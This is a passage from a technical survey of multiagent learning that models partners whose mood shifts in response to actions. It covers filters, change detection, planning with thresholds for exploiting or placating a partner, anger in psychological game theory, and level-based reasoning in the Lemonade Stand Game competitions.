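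*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) describes a related problem called shadowing, in which an opponent changes but the learner's current behaviour never reveals the change. The R-max# algorithm addresses this by revisiting situations the learner has not seen for a while and treating them as unexplored. This works well if revisiting them is harmless. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* lists safe exploration among the field's open problems, and it matters with an irritable partner because testing how the partner reacts changes the partner's internal state.

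Some reactions are permanent, as in an example from *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022). Alice has two actions, and she earns 2 a round if Bob's action matches hers and 0 if it does not. Bob also has a safe action that earns her 1 whatever she does. One possible Bob matches her first action until she tries the second, then plays safe forever. Another matches her second action until she tries the first, then plays safe forever. Alice could earn 2 a round against either if she knew which Bob she faced, but her first move may rule out that outcome before she has learned anything. The best she can guarantee is an average of 1.5, by choosing one action at random and sticking to it.

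The main theorem covers forgiving partners, meaning that if Alice commits to one action for good, her long-run average payoff depends only on that action and not on what happened before. Even so, in some games with three or more actions, every learning algorithm does worse than the best fixed action against at least one such partner. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the guaranteed shortfall is close to 1/18 for three actions and approaches 1/2 as the number of actions grows. The partner in the proof keeps increasing the time Alice must stick with an action before he settles down, so none of her trials is long enough.

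This partner is a worst case, and Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming instead that partners adapt rationally towards the shared goal. An observer who knows the shift rule is much better placed, because it knows how the partner reacts before testing anything. The theorem is a reason to doubt that a learner could acquire such a rule from interaction alone, without assumptions about which rules are plausible.

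### How fast to forget

A filter that expects switches discounts old evidence, and the assumed switching probability determines how quickly. With chance switches, the calm and irritated partners give these beliefs in calm:

| Assumed switching probability | After a long run of cooperation | After one defection | After two defections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.997 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
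| 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Even a calm partner defects once in ten rounds. If the observer assumes a 0.3 probability that the partner's mood changes between rounds, it would treat every such defection as a change of mood. At 0.01, it tolerates occasional defections but takes longer to notice a real change. At 0.5, it would judge the partner's mood from the latest move alone.

Many algorithms discount or discard old observations without modeling the partner. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe two versions of a standard method for choosing among options with unknown payoffs. One gives older rewards less weight, and the other drops everything outside a recent window. Shortening the memory increases estimation error, but lengthening it makes the estimate depend more on how the partner used to behave. A short memory can also lose the cause of a change. In Das and Dube's experiment, once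 mutual defections filled the ten-round window, it no longer included the rounds that led to them.

The right rate is usually unknown. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) addresses this with an algorithm that restarts a basic learner at different settings, which lets it adapt to the number of times the opponent changes policy without knowing that number beforehand. The algorithm counts these changes but does not model what causes them.

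### Algorithms for tracking a changing partner

Early methods for modelling other agents assumed fixed behaviour to avoid having to track changes, according to *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*. In 2017 Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sorted dozens of algorithms by how they handle a changing opponent. Some ignore the changes, some forget old data, some prepare for particular kinds of opponent, and some learn a model of the opponent and revise it when it fails. The most sophisticated reason about what the opponent thinks. I-POMDPs belong to this last group, but the survey's comparison of algorithms lists "No" for them under opponent adaptation. That is fair if adaptation means a change in the opponent's decision rule, because I-POMDPs assume constant frames, which rule out such a change.

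Particle filters are the most direct way to compute the update when there are too many possible partners to list. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* introduced a version for I-POMDPs. The observer keeps a sample of possible states, called particles, moves each one forward, weights it by how well it explains the new observation, and then draws a new sample in proportion to the weights. If 970 of 1,000 particles start out calm, about 485 are still calm after a stingy move and 515 are irritated. Observing a defection then gives the calm particles a total weight of 48.5 and the irritated ones 412, so the new sample has about 105 calm particles, in line with the exact answer of 0.11.

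In an I-POMDP, each particle also carries the partner's beliefs, and the number of particles grows exponentially with the reasoning level. If frames are constant, so that the partner's mood is fixed, the expected number of irritated particles among 1,000 falls to about 0.0003 after ten cooperative moves. In practice none remain, and the estimated probability of irritation stays at zero unless a shift rule adds irritated particles back.

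One could also learn a fixed controller whose internal states represent the partner's moods. In *Bayesian Learning of Other Agents' Finite Controllers for Interactive POMDPs*, Panella and Gmytrasiewicz (2016) infer a partner's finite state controller from observed behaviour without setting the number of internal states in advance. The controller stays the same once planning begins, so this suits a partner whose moods follow a regular pattern. However, the observer gathers all its data before it starts planning. If nobody provoked the partner during that first phase, the data don't show how it reacts to provocation.

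Change detection tests only whether the partner still behaves as before. The classic method, CUSUM, keeps a running score. In the example, each defection adds ln 8 ≈ 2.08, each cooperative move subtracts ln 4.5 ≈ 1.50, and the score never falls below zero. With the alarm threshold at 4, two defections in a row trigger it. An irritated partner triggers the alarm in just under three rounds on average, and a calm one causes a false alarm about once every 110 rounds. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory* (2026) reviews later systems that act on the changes they detect. One of them, MBCD, limits the rate of false alarms, creates a new policy for each new situation and reuses an old policy when its situation returns.

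Such detectors need the opponent's policy to stay fixed for a while between changes. *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) notes that earlier methods assume an opponent keeps one policy for several episodes, because frequent switching would make its behaviour look random. The irritable partner can switch often enough to look random. If the observer alternates stingy and generous moves, the partner ends up cooperating 40% of the time after stingy moves and 60% after generous ones, or 50% overall. A tally of the partner's moves alone would look like a series of coin tosses, but sorting them by the observer's preceding move reveals the pattern.

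Instead of learning a response, an agent can choose one from a library of stored policies. In *Bayesian Policy Reuse* (2015), the agent maintains a belief about which known type of task it faces and uses that belief to pick a policy. A larger library covers more cases, but the agent takes longer to narrow down the options. Later researchers adapted the idea to opponents. In the experiments of *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (2018), library methods quickly recognised which stationary strategy an opponent was using, but failed against an opponent that reasoned about the agent and chose its strategy accordingly. A method that allowed for such reasoning did much better against that opponent, but slightly worse against opponents that switched strategies at random.

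A more recent system combines a library with gradual forgetting. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, built an agent for Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, that weights a set of learned partner strategies by how well each predicts the partner's moves. After every step it shares a fraction α of the total weight equally among all K strategies:

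new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α/K

With two strategies and α = 0.2, this is 0.8p + 0.1, the chance-switching prediction from the example. When the experimenters replaced the partner halfway through an episode, a version without the sharing step failed to update and earned less in the second half. The full agent also scored higher than two comparison agents in a study with 119 human participants, but that study compared whole systems and did not test the sharing step separately. Li and colleagues note that the agent's influence may change its partner. But α is constant, so the update cannot connect a change in the partner to what the agent has just done.

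### Good forecasts and good decisions

Predicting another agent better does not guarantee better play. *Epistemic Social Learning* (Shukla, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) compared four learners on twelve small games against opponents who switched behaviour every 200 rounds and occasionally in between. It measured regret, the payoff lost in the 100 rounds after each switch compared with a player who knew the opponent's true behaviour. A filter that allowed for switches predicted the opponents best but had the highest regret, 207.8. The paper's own method, which keeps revising its descriptions of the possible behaviours as it plays, had the lowest, 163.0.

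The losing filter used randomly chosen descriptions that it never revised, so the result is weak evidence about a switching filter with accurate ones. The opponents also switched regardless of what the learner did. Still, a plausible explanation for the gap between prediction and payoff is that much of what a forecaster gets right makes no difference to the decision. In a separate test, Shukla and colleagues changed the opponents' behaviour by set amounts. Small changes altered the best response in only 5 of 36 cases, and large ones in 26. They also prove that a description can predict better under the learner's present policy and yet lead to worse play after a switch, because it merges behaviours that the present policy never separates. "Susceptible" and "unflappable" behaviour, for example, look the same while every move is generous.

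The observer's evidence also always lags behind the partner's latest reaction, and no filter can remove this lag. In the example, the observer's belief that the partner is calm falls from 0.97 when the observer makes a stingy move to 0.485 by the time the partner replies, even though the observer sees nothing new in between. The observer can calculate this drop only because it knows the shift rule.

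In *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent*, Lyu and Xu (2026) study a player who tries a strategy in practice games against an opponent who learns from them, then decides whether the strategy is good enough to use once more. No amount of past success justifies selecting it immediately, since the opponent may have adapted after the last practice game. A stopping rule based only on the public record fails because the opponent can foresee when practice will end and adapt just before. The player therefore has to stop at a partly random moment that the opponent cannot predict.

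The guarantee is expensive. Let q be the win rate that the player requires, Δ the margin by which the strategy starts above it, and ε the tolerated probability of wrongly selecting a strategy that has fallen below it. The number of practice games must be of the order of

q(1 − q) / (εΔ²)

With q = 0.6, Δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, this comes to 600 games, ignoring constant factors. If the player could be sure that the opponent never changes, ln(1/ε) would replace 1/ε and about 28 games would be enough. The player needs the 600 games even against an opponent who doesn't adapt, because the player cannot rule out adaptation. The margin must also last through the practice, so the win rate can fall by at most about 0.0003 per game. These are worst-case figures, for an opponent who may choose when and how to change.

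## Planning when actions change the partner

A planner that knows how its moves affect a partner can weigh a move's immediate reward against its effect on the partner's mood. In the earlier example, the partner is either calm or irritated. A generous move gives the planner a reward of 3 if the partner is calm and 0 if the partner is irritated, while a stingy move gives 5 if the partner is calm and 1 if the partner is irritated. As before, a stingy move irritates a calm partner with probability 0.5 and never calms an irritated one, and a generous move calms an irritated partner with probability 0.4 and never irritates a calm one. The reward depends on the partner's mood at the time of the move, before any change. For now, the planner can see the mood.

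A planner who thinks the mood is fixed is always stingy, because 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, it expects 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 from a calm partner. In fact the partner soon becomes irritated and stays that way, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 from then on. The true value V of a calm start therefore satisfies

V = 5 + 0.9 × (0.5V + 0.5 × 10)

which gives about 17.3. Constant generosity would have earned 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. Better information about the partner's present mood would not help this planner, since a stingy move looks best in both moods.

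Crandall and Goodrich (2010) describe a similar problem with partners who learn. An agent that maximises its payoff given its current beliefs can teach its partners strategies that hurt it later, so it may do better by not maximising in this way.

### Three regimes

Let V_C and V_I be the values of facing a calm and an irritated partner under the best plan. In each line below, the first option is the generous move:

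- V_C = max { 3 + γV_C , 5 + γ(0.5V_C + 0.5V_I) }
- V_I = max { γ(0.4V_C + 0.6V_I) , 1 + γV_I }

Both choices depend on D = V_C − V_I, how much more a calm partner is worth than an irritated one. With a calm partner, a stingy move gains 2 now but has a 0.5 chance of losing D from the next round on, so generosity is better when 0.5γD > 2, that is, when γD > 4. With an irritated partner, a generous move gives up 1 now for a 0.4 chance of gaining D, so generosity is better when γD > 2.5.

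The gap D in turn depends on the plan. If the planner is always stingy, D = 4/(1 − 0.5γ), and this plan is best until γD exceeds 2.5, which happens when γ is above 10/21 (about 0.476). The planner should then be generous to an irritated partner. If it is still stingy with a calm one, D = 5/(1 − 0.1γ), and γD exceeds 4 when γ is above 20/27 (about 0.741). Above that value, the best plan is to be generous all the time.

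The values from a calm start show the change of plan:

| Plan | γ = 0.4 | γ = 0.6 | γ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always stingy | 6.67 | 8.21 | 17.3 |
| Stingy when calm, generous when irritated | 6.60 | 8.51 | 25.3 |
| Always generous | 5.00 | 7.50 | 30.0 |

We can also read γ as the probability that the game continues after each round. The two thresholds then correspond to games that last 1.9 and 3.9 rounds on average, so the planner does not need to be very patient to benefit from being generous.

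In the middle regime, the planner alternates between exploiting the partner and calming it with generosity. Exploitation lasts two rounds on average and earns 10 in total. Calming the partner then takes 2.5 rounds, which earn nothing. The planner averages about 2.2 a round, compared with 3 for constant generosity. It accepts the lower average because the rounds that earn 5 come first.

A more forgiving partner does worse. If a generous move calmed an irritated partner with probability above 0.75, alternating would beat constant generosity at every discount factor, because the damage would be so easy to undo.

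### A known last round

Now suppose the game has a fixed number of rounds and no discounting. In the last round, the partner's mood afterwards doesn't matter, so the planner is stingy and earns 5 if the partner is calm and 1 if not, a gap of 4. With two rounds left, a stingy move towards a calm partner gains 2 but has a 0.5 chance of losing that 4, so being stingy and being generous tie. With three rounds left, the gap is 5.4, so a stingy move gains 2 but loses 2.7 on average. The gap is even larger in earlier rounds. Exploiting a calm partner is therefore better only in the last round, and breaks even in the round before.

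If the partner starts calm, nine generous moves followed by a stingy one earn 32 over ten rounds, compared with about 18 for constant stinginess. If the partner is already irritated, generosity is still worthwhile with two rounds left, since it lowers the current payoff by 1 but raises the next one by 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 on average.

These results show three ways a planner can use a shift rule. Prevention means giving up an immediate gain to keep the partner in a favourable state, as the patient planner does with a calm partner. Repair means accepting a loss to bring the partner back to that state. Timed exploitation means taking the gain once too little of the game remains for the partner's reaction to matter. All three describe what benefits the planner, and whether it ought to treat a partner this way is a separate question.

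In *A model of risk and mental state shifts during social interaction*, Hula, Vilares and colleagues (2018) extended the I-POMDP so that players in a trust game could irritate each other. One of their simulated players won back an irritated partner with a better return than the partner expected.

### Moods the planner cannot see

Hiding the partner's mood matters only when the planner is moderately patient, because a very patient or very impatient planner has the same best move in both moods. Suppose γ = 0.6 and the planner must move now without seeing the mood, but will see it from the next round on. The planner should be generous if it assigns a probability below about 0.41 to the partner being calm, and stingy otherwise.

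A planner that never sees the partner's mood has to infer it from the partner's replies. (The planner must not see its own payoffs either, because they would reveal the mood.) But the planner's move affects the mood before the partner replies. Suppose the planner tests for irritation with a stingy move. With the earlier figures, a partner who was already irritated defects with probability 0.8, and one who was calm defects with probability 0.45, because the test may have irritated it. A defection therefore raises the odds that the partner was irritated beforehand by a factor of only 1.8. After a generous move the two probabilities are 0.52 and 0.1, so a defection raises those odds by a factor of 5.2. The generous move also affects the mood, but a defection after it is much less likely to have been caused by the move itself.

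The planner may also not know how easily the partner takes offence. Suppose moods are visible, γ is 0.9, and the partner is either susceptible, as in the example, or unflappable, so that it never becomes irritated. Constant generosity earns 30 with either type. The planner could instead be stingy until it sees irritation, then repair the damage and remain generous, which earns 50 with an unflappable partner and about 28.3 with a susceptible one. Testing the partner this way is worthwhile unless the probability that it is susceptible is above 0.92.

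Carmel and Markovitch (1998), in *How to explore your opponent's strategy (almost) optimally*, proposed this kind of calculation for agents that are uncertain about an opponent. The agent keeps a probability distribution over models of the opponent and looks ahead to judge each action by its long-run contribution to expected payoff. A shift rule adds the harm done by the test to that calculation. Work on deception often leaves out this harm. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) point out in *ℵ-IPOMDP* that such work typically assumes a deceiver can learn a victim's reactions by trial and error without the victim getting irritated or otherwise changing its behaviour.

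### Damage that cannot be undone

If generosity never calms an irritated partner, the middle regime disappears. The planner exploits the partner when γ is below 2/3 and is generous to a calm partner when γ is above 2/3. Once the partner is irritated, the planner gains nothing from generosity and is stingy for the rest of the game.

The threshold for prevention falls only from 0.741 to 0.667, but mistakes become much more damaging. With γ = 0.9, a planner who makes one stingy move and then returns to the best plan loses about 0.9 on average when repair is possible, and 7 when it is not. Testing an unknown partner also becomes riskier. Being stingy until the partner first shows irritation now yields only 17.3 if the partner is susceptible, so the test is worthwhile only if the probability that the partner is susceptible is below 0.61.

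### When each agent can shift the other

So far the partner has only reacted. Suppose instead that both agents are planners whose moods follow the same shift rule, and that an irritated agent is always stingy. If both are irritated, neither makes the generous move that would calm the other, so they stay irritated. If only one is irritated, the other may become irritated too, even if it keeps trying to repair the damage. In each round of trying, there is a 0.2 chance that both end up calm and a 0.3 chance that both end up irritated. A single irritation therefore leads to permanent mutual irritation 60% of the time.

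An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. Here, with γ = 0.9, the agents are in equilibrium if each is generous whenever it is calm. Each earns 30, and an agent who slips once expects about 25.9. That is a loss of 4.1, compared with 0.9 when only the partner had a temper. An agent who overlooks its own temper would still estimate the loss at 0.9.

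An equilibrium is easy to find in this small game because irritation follows a known rule and both moods are visible. Hula and colleagues write that it is not yet clear whether a suitable notion of equilibrium can be defined for their model, for instance as the players' reasoning levels increase without limit. Several features of the model make this difficult. Equilibrium normally requires every player to make a best response, but an irritated player stops planning ahead and disregards what it has learned about its partner. A calm player does not foresee its own irritation, so even its calm choices are best responses to a future that may not happen. Players also become irritated when a partner's action falls short of what they expected, so an equilibrium would require strategies, expectations and moods that are all consistent with one another.

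Hula and colleagues suggest two starting points. One is Kuhn's theorem, by which drawing a complete plan at random before the game is equivalent to randomising separately at each decision, provided the player remembers everything it has seen and done. The other is Harsanyi's 1973 treatment of mixed strategies, in which small random disturbances to each player's payoffs, seen only by that player, make its choices look random to others. Both seem to suit a player whose behaviour blends a calm and an irritated policy. But neither covers how the blend should depend on what the other player does, and that dependence is the new element in the model.

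### Equilibria with changing types

Equilibria do exist for one class of games in which everyone's actions change everyone's types. In *A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games with asymmetric information*, Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2015) studied players whose types follow

Q_i(x_i′ | x_i, a)

where x_i is player i's present type, x_i′ is the next one, and a is the joint action. This is a shift rule in the sense of G, except that the change does not depend on a private observation. Since rewards depend on types, a type can be a mood that alters what a player wants. They gave a method that works backwards from the last round and finds all equilibria of a certain form, in which each player acts on its own present type and on a public belief about everyone's types. The method requires solving an equation at every step, and they left open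 whether a solution always exists.

*Existence of structured perfect Bayesian equilibrium in dynamic games of asymmetric information* (Vasal, 2020) proves that such an equilibrium exists in games with a finite number of rounds. The proof first requires players to choose every action with at least a small probability ε, so that no observed action has probability zero and Bayes' rule always applies. A standard fixed-point theorem shows that this restricted game has an equilibrium, and letting ε shrink to zero gives one for the original game.

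Vasal's result shows that shifting types do not in themselves prevent equilibrium. But it assumes that the shift rules are common knowledge, that all actions are public, and that players always know their own type and consider their own future types when planning. Hula and colleagues' players do not always know their own tempers, and they do not consider their future tempers when planning. Vasal also sets no limit on how deeply players reason.

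In *On Markov Games Played by Bayesian and Boundedly-Rational Players*, Chandrasekaran, Chen and Doshi (2017) limit how deeply players can represent nested beliefs. A player cannot tell apart partner types that differ only in beliefs nested beyond that limit. A strategy is "comprehensible" to a player if it prescribes the same behaviour for all the types the player cannot distinguish. Otherwise the player could not calculate what to expect. In equilibrium, every strategy must be comprehensible to the other players and a best response to their strategies. Some games have no such equilibrium, which Chandrasekaran and colleagues accept as a consequence of limited reasoning.

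They found such equilibria in two cooperative problems. When two agents shared a broadcast channel for two steps, there were three exact equilibria without randomisation, compared with six for players with unlimited reasoning. In these games, an agent's type changes because its beliefs change, but its preferences stay fixed. In one example, a human may get less out of collecting food with a robot than alone, and the robot cannot change that.

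The question does not arise in I-POMDPs, because each agent plans from its own beliefs, whether or not they match the other agent's plans. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Achieving Equilibrium in Interactive POMDPs*, showed that play still approaches a subjective equilibrium if the agents' initial beliefs are compatible with the truth. In a subjective equilibrium, each agent responds optimally to beliefs that its observations never contradict. However, they found it hard to come up with initial beliefs that were both natural and compatible. Shifts in the partner's internal state are likely to make this harder, because an agent's initial beliefs must then also allow for the way its partner actually changes.

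### Anger that depends on expectations

Psychological game theory covers motivations in which preferences depend directly on one's own or others' beliefs (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2022, *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*). A player's attitude to another player can then change while the first player's utility function stays fixed, because the beliefs that enter the function have changed.

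Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith (2019), in *Frustration, Aggression, and Anger in Leader-Follower Games*, apply this to anger. A player's frustration is the amount by which its prospects have fallen:

frustration = max { 0, payoff expected at the start − best payoff still attainable }

In the simplest version, a frustrated player i then maximises

own payoff − θ × frustration × other player's payoff

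where θ is i's sensitivity to anger. In their main example, Ann can make a fair offer, which gives her and Bob 2 each, or a greedy one. Bob can accept the greedy offer, in which case Ann gets 3 and Bob gets 1, or reject it and leave both with nothing.

Suppose Bob expected the fair offer and receives the greedy one. His frustration is 2 − 1 = 1, so accepting is worth 1 − 3θ to him and rejecting is worth 0. He rejects if θ is above 1/3. If he expected the greedy offer and planned to accept it, he isn't frustrated and accepts, however irritable he is. When θ is above 1/3, there are therefore two equilibria without randomisation: one in which Ann is greedy and Bob accepts, and one in which Ann is fair because Bob would reject the greedy offer.

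In another equilibrium, both randomise. With θ = 1, Ann is greedy half the time and Bob rejects a third of the greedy offers. If Bob is more irritable, Ann is greedy more often in this equilibrium, because he is willing to accept some greedy offers only if he expects less.

The shift rule G does not depend on what j expected. It could also take j's belief b_j as an input, and the three theorems on I-POMDPs would still hold, because b_j is already part of the hidden state. If anger depends on what j expected several steps ago, the state has to store that earlier expectation too.

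The outcome also depends on whom the player blames. Simple anger can fall on a bystander, as when a handyman hits his thumb and takes it out on his apprentice. In a second version, players blame only those whose actions caused the disappointment, and in a third, only those who intended it. Under the third version, a fair offer backed by a threat of rejection is no longer an equilibrium, because Bob is certain that Ann planned to be fair, so he treats a greedy offer as a slip and accepts it. Blame for intentions depends on what Bob believes about Ann's beliefs and plans. If Ann's reasoning is too shallow to distinguish Bobs who differ only in those beliefs, Bob's strategy may not be comprehensible to her in Chandrasekaran and colleagues' sense.

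The evidence suggests that expectations matter. Battigalli and colleagues cite an experiment in which students told that a typical offer was $4–$5 rejected low offers more often than students told that it was $1–$2. The evidence on blame is mixed. In a test of the thumb example, people were frustrated but did not punish the bystander, which counts against simple anger. In another experiment, many people punished an agent whose risky investment on their behalf failed by chance, which suggests that they did not blame intentions alone.

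Being prone to anger can benefit a player. In two-player games where one player moves and the other responds, and no player is ever indifferent between outcomes it can choose between, Battigalli and colleagues proved that an anger-prone responder earns at least as much as one who cares only about money. In the payoff example, susceptibility likewise benefits the partner, because the patient planner is always generous to a susceptible partner but would always exploit an unflappable one.

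Alon and colleagues build a similar defence into agents with a low reasoning level. In their 12-round version of the offer game, a sender who reasons more deeply opens with a high offer to pass for someone who makes offers at random. The receiver concludes that rejecting offers would not change later ones and accepts the low offers that follow. To counter this, the receiver checks whether the sender's behaviour fits its expectations. If it does not, the receiver switches to a defensive plan, even if that lowers its own payoff. The receiver does not need to understand the deception. The threat of the switch is enough to limit what the sender can gain, and outcomes in the simulations became more equal.

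Psychological games do not yet cover Hula and colleagues' trust game. The 2019 models have two stages, and players know each other's sensitivity to anger. If nobody randomises and there are no chance events, frustration never occurs in equilibrium play and matters only as a threat. In a single round of the trust game, anger does not change such an equilibrium, because the investor moves first and cannot retaliate. In the repeated game, real investors can and do respond to a poor return by withholding the next investment.

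The models also assume that anger doesn't impair a player's reasoning. Battigalli and colleagues describe an experiment in which angered people did better in a contest of strength but worse in one that required calm reasoning, and their approach can represent only the improvement. An interview in Bocconi University's *Psychological game theory* (2022) describes the same limit across the field, which treats emotions as part of a rational player's utility and is not equipped to model anger that impairs thinking.

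## Parameterised interactive POMDPs

An I-POMDP agent can only recognise partners whose models are among its candidates. The 2005 definition leaves the choice of candidates to the modeller, and the agent's plans can fail badly if no candidate resembles the real partner. To reduce this risk, *Using Iterated Reasoning to Predict Opponent Strategies* (Wunder, Kaisers and colleagues, 2011) replaces the list of candidates with a continuous range of policies. This parameterised I-POMDP (PI-POMDP) keeps the non-manipulability assumption. But because it describes each agent's way of choosing with a few numbers, it is easy to see what would have to change if that assumption were dropped.

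### A range of policies at each level

A PI-POMDP is built from rules that each map the current state to an action, such as "repeat your last action" or "pick an action at random". A vector X gives the probability of playing each rule. The player draws a rule at every step instead of keeping one chosen at the start, so a player that gives the "repeat" rule probability 0.8 uses it in about four steps out of five.

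Behavioural economists' models of reasoning levels tend to assign one exact strategy to each level, such as random play at level 0 and the best response to it at level 1. In a PI-POMDP, level 0 is a family of players, and the best response may differ between members. Wunder and colleagues work out the best response across the range of X and describe the resulting policies with a new parameter that has as few numbers as possible. These policies form the next level, so the modeller doesn't have to choose one policy to represent each level.

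### Three lemonade sellers

Their test case was the Lemonade-stand Game, in which three sellers share a round island with 12 beaches, arranged like the hours on a clock. Each day for 100 days, they choose beaches simultaneously and then see where everyone is. Customers go to the nearest stand. A seller's payoff is the distance to the next seller clockwise plus the distance to the next anticlockwise. In an example from Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder's *The Lemonade Stand Game Competition* (2011), sellers at 3, 6 and 10 o'clock earn 8, 7 and 9. If two sellers share a beach, they get 6 each and the third gets 12. If all three do, each gets 8. The payoffs always total 24.

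Two sellers who stay on opposite sides of the island share 18 between them, and the third gets 6 wherever it goes. The sellers' difficulty is settling who pairs with whom, and where. Equilibrium analysis does not help much, because even with one seller's beach fixed, Sykulski, Chapman and colleagues count 53 equilibria without randomisation in *EA2*. In trial runs before the first competition, Zinkevich found that a program that never moved beat a variety of sophisticated ones.

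A level-0 seller in the PI-POMDP has two rules. It stays on yesterday's beach with probability X, and otherwise picks a beach at random.

### Level 1 sets up opposite the steadier rival

Suppose a level-1 seller faces two level-0 rivals, B and C, who stay where they are with probabilities X and Y. The first theorem of Wunder and colleagues gives the level-1 seller's best beach. The proof starts from the fact that level-0 sellers do not respond to anyone, so the level-1 seller's choice today does not affect where its rivals go tomorrow, and it can maximise today's expected payoff.

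First consider a day on which B stays and C picks at random. If the level-1 seller sets up a beaches away from B, where a is at most 6, there are four possibilities:

- C lands on the level-1 seller's beach (probability 1/12), and the payoff is 6.
- C lands on B's beach (probability 1/12), and the payoff is 12.
- C lands on the shorter stretch between them (probability (a − 1)/12), and the payoff averages 12 − a/2.
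- C lands on the longer stretch (probability (11 − a)/12), and the payoff averages 6 + a/2.

Weighting each payoff by its probability gives

V(a) = 6 + a − a²/12

This is highest at a = 6, directly opposite B, where it equals 9.

If both rivals pick at random, every beach is worth 8. If both stay, every beach on the longer stretch between them is worth the same. Only the days on which exactly one rival stays affect the choice, and these have probability X(1 − Y) for B and Y(1 − X) for C. Put B at 12 o'clock and C at D o'clock, with D no more than 6. The best position, counted clockwise from B, is then

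a = 6 + D · Y(1 − X) / [X(1 − Y) + Y(1 − X)]

The level-1 seller sets up opposite B when the fraction is 0 and opposite C when it is 1. Suppose C is at 4 o'clock, B stays with probability 0.9 and C stays with probability 0.5. The fraction is then 0.1 and a is 6.4, so the best beach is at 6 o'clock, opposite B. If the rivals are equally likely to stay, a is 8, which is as far as possible from both.

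The seller has to estimate X and Y from what it sees. For each rival, it uses

estimate = (w + number of stays) / (2w + number of days observed)

The parameter w measures how strongly the seller holds to an initial guess of 1/2, and it distinguishes one level-1 seller from another. Suppose B, at 12 o'clock, has stayed on all four days observed, while C, now at 4 o'clock, has stayed on three of them. A seller with w = 0 sets up at 6 o'clock, one with w = 1 at 7 and one with w = 10 at 8. The PI-POMDP keeps all of these as level-1 policies.

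### Level 2 stays put

The best response to two level-1 sellers is to stay still, because each of them prefers to be opposite whichever rival moves less. When one of them moves, the other sees this and gives more weight to the seller who stays.

A payoff table from Sykulski and colleagues shows how much this can earn. The table includes a "follower", a simple strategy related to level 1, which sits opposite a rival's previous position and prefers a rival who stays put.

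| The two rivals | Average payoff from staying put | Average payoff from following |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two followers | 12 | 8 |
| One follower, one random | 9 | 8 |
| One follower, one who stays put | 7.5 | 6 |
| Two who stay put | 8 | 9 |
| One who stays put, one random | 8 | 9 |
| Two random | 8 | 8 |

Two followers both go opposite the seller who stays, so they end up on the same beach with 6 each.

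A level-2 seller facing one level-1 and one level-0 seller has to look steadier than the level-0 seller. It stays in place until the level-0 seller has moved a certain number of times. It then either stays while the level-1 seller settles opposite it, or moves opposite the level-0 seller if that seller is too close. Wunder and colleagues only sketch the proofs for level 2. The level-2 parameter describes how readily a seller leaves a poor position, and at higher levels sellers wait longer and longer before moving.

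### How the levels did in competition

Wunder and colleagues tested the levels on programs that teams had submitted to open competitions in 2009 and 2010. They estimated each program's level from its scores against idealised sellers of each level. Each estimate combines a level and a parameter. For example, 0.83 means a level-0 seller who stays with probability 0.83, and 2.63 means a level-2 seller who stays in a poor starting position with probability 0.63.

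Programs with higher estimated levels scored better. Estimated level accounted for 77% of the variation in scores in 2009 (R² = 0.77) and 34% in 2010 (R² = 0.34). The drop isn't surprising, because the 2010 programs differed less. Of the eight 2009 programs listed, five resembled level 0 and three resembled level 2, whereas all nine in 2010 resembled level 2. Zinkevich and colleagues report a similar change in behaviour, with two sellers sitting opposite each other in 67.6% of rounds in the first competition and 96.7% in the second. Both R² values may make the model look better than it is, since a program that scores well against idealised sellers is likely to score well against real ones too.

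A better test is the prediction that reasoning far beyond the other players lowers a player's score. Wunder and colleagues reran both competitions with two agents of their own, a level-1 agent modified to quickly move opposite a rival and a very patient level-2.975 agent.

| Added agent | Against the 2009 field | Against the 2010 field |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level 1, modified | 1st of 10, with 8.72 | 10th of 11, with 7.80 |
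| Level 2.975 | 5th of 10, with 8.10 | 1st of 11, with 8.30 |

The reversal fits the prediction. They say that winning is, in a sense, easy, since the only missing information is the average level of the field. But they ran these tests after the competitions, and they acknowledge that it is hard to identify the right level without access to the other programs. *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026) studies a two-player version of this problem, in which an agent switches among a fixed library of policies without knowing its opponent's level.

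The 2011 competition tested the approach without hindsight. Each beach now had a random number of customers, from one to three, and each customer was worth 6, so an even share averaged 48 a day. Wunder, Kaisers and colleagues (*A Framework for Modeling Population Strategies by Depth of Reasoning*, 2012) entered the winning agent, which scored 50.397, ahead of Harvard's with 48.995.

Their 2012 model adds a measure of patience. A seller in a poor position totals its losses from staying, and moves when they outweigh the discounted gain it expects if a rival moves first. Taking the best beach and waiting for the other sellers to leave is worthwhile if they are impatient, but a lesser beach may be better if they are patient, because the other two may end up fighting over the best one. An agent using the full model beat the competition winner by 50.48 to 50.06 in a rerun with all the entrants.

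Wunder and colleagues then estimated levels from the programs' moves instead of their payoffs. The level of the opening move gave an R² of 0.73, and the level of later moves gave 0.72. Combining both with patience gave 0.83, though a close fit is easy to get with three measures and only eight programs. Programs that opened at level 2 did best, and those that opened at level 3 did worse, because most of the other programs opened at level 1 or below.

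Chapman was on the team that won the first competition with EA2, but the team's later entries failed. In *Winning, and losing, the Lemonade Stand Game*, Chapman concludes that a model's predictive accuracy matters more than its realism. Likewise, the PI-POMDP's success in these competitions is evidence that it predicts well, but doesn't show that the programs reasoned in levels.

### What stays fixed

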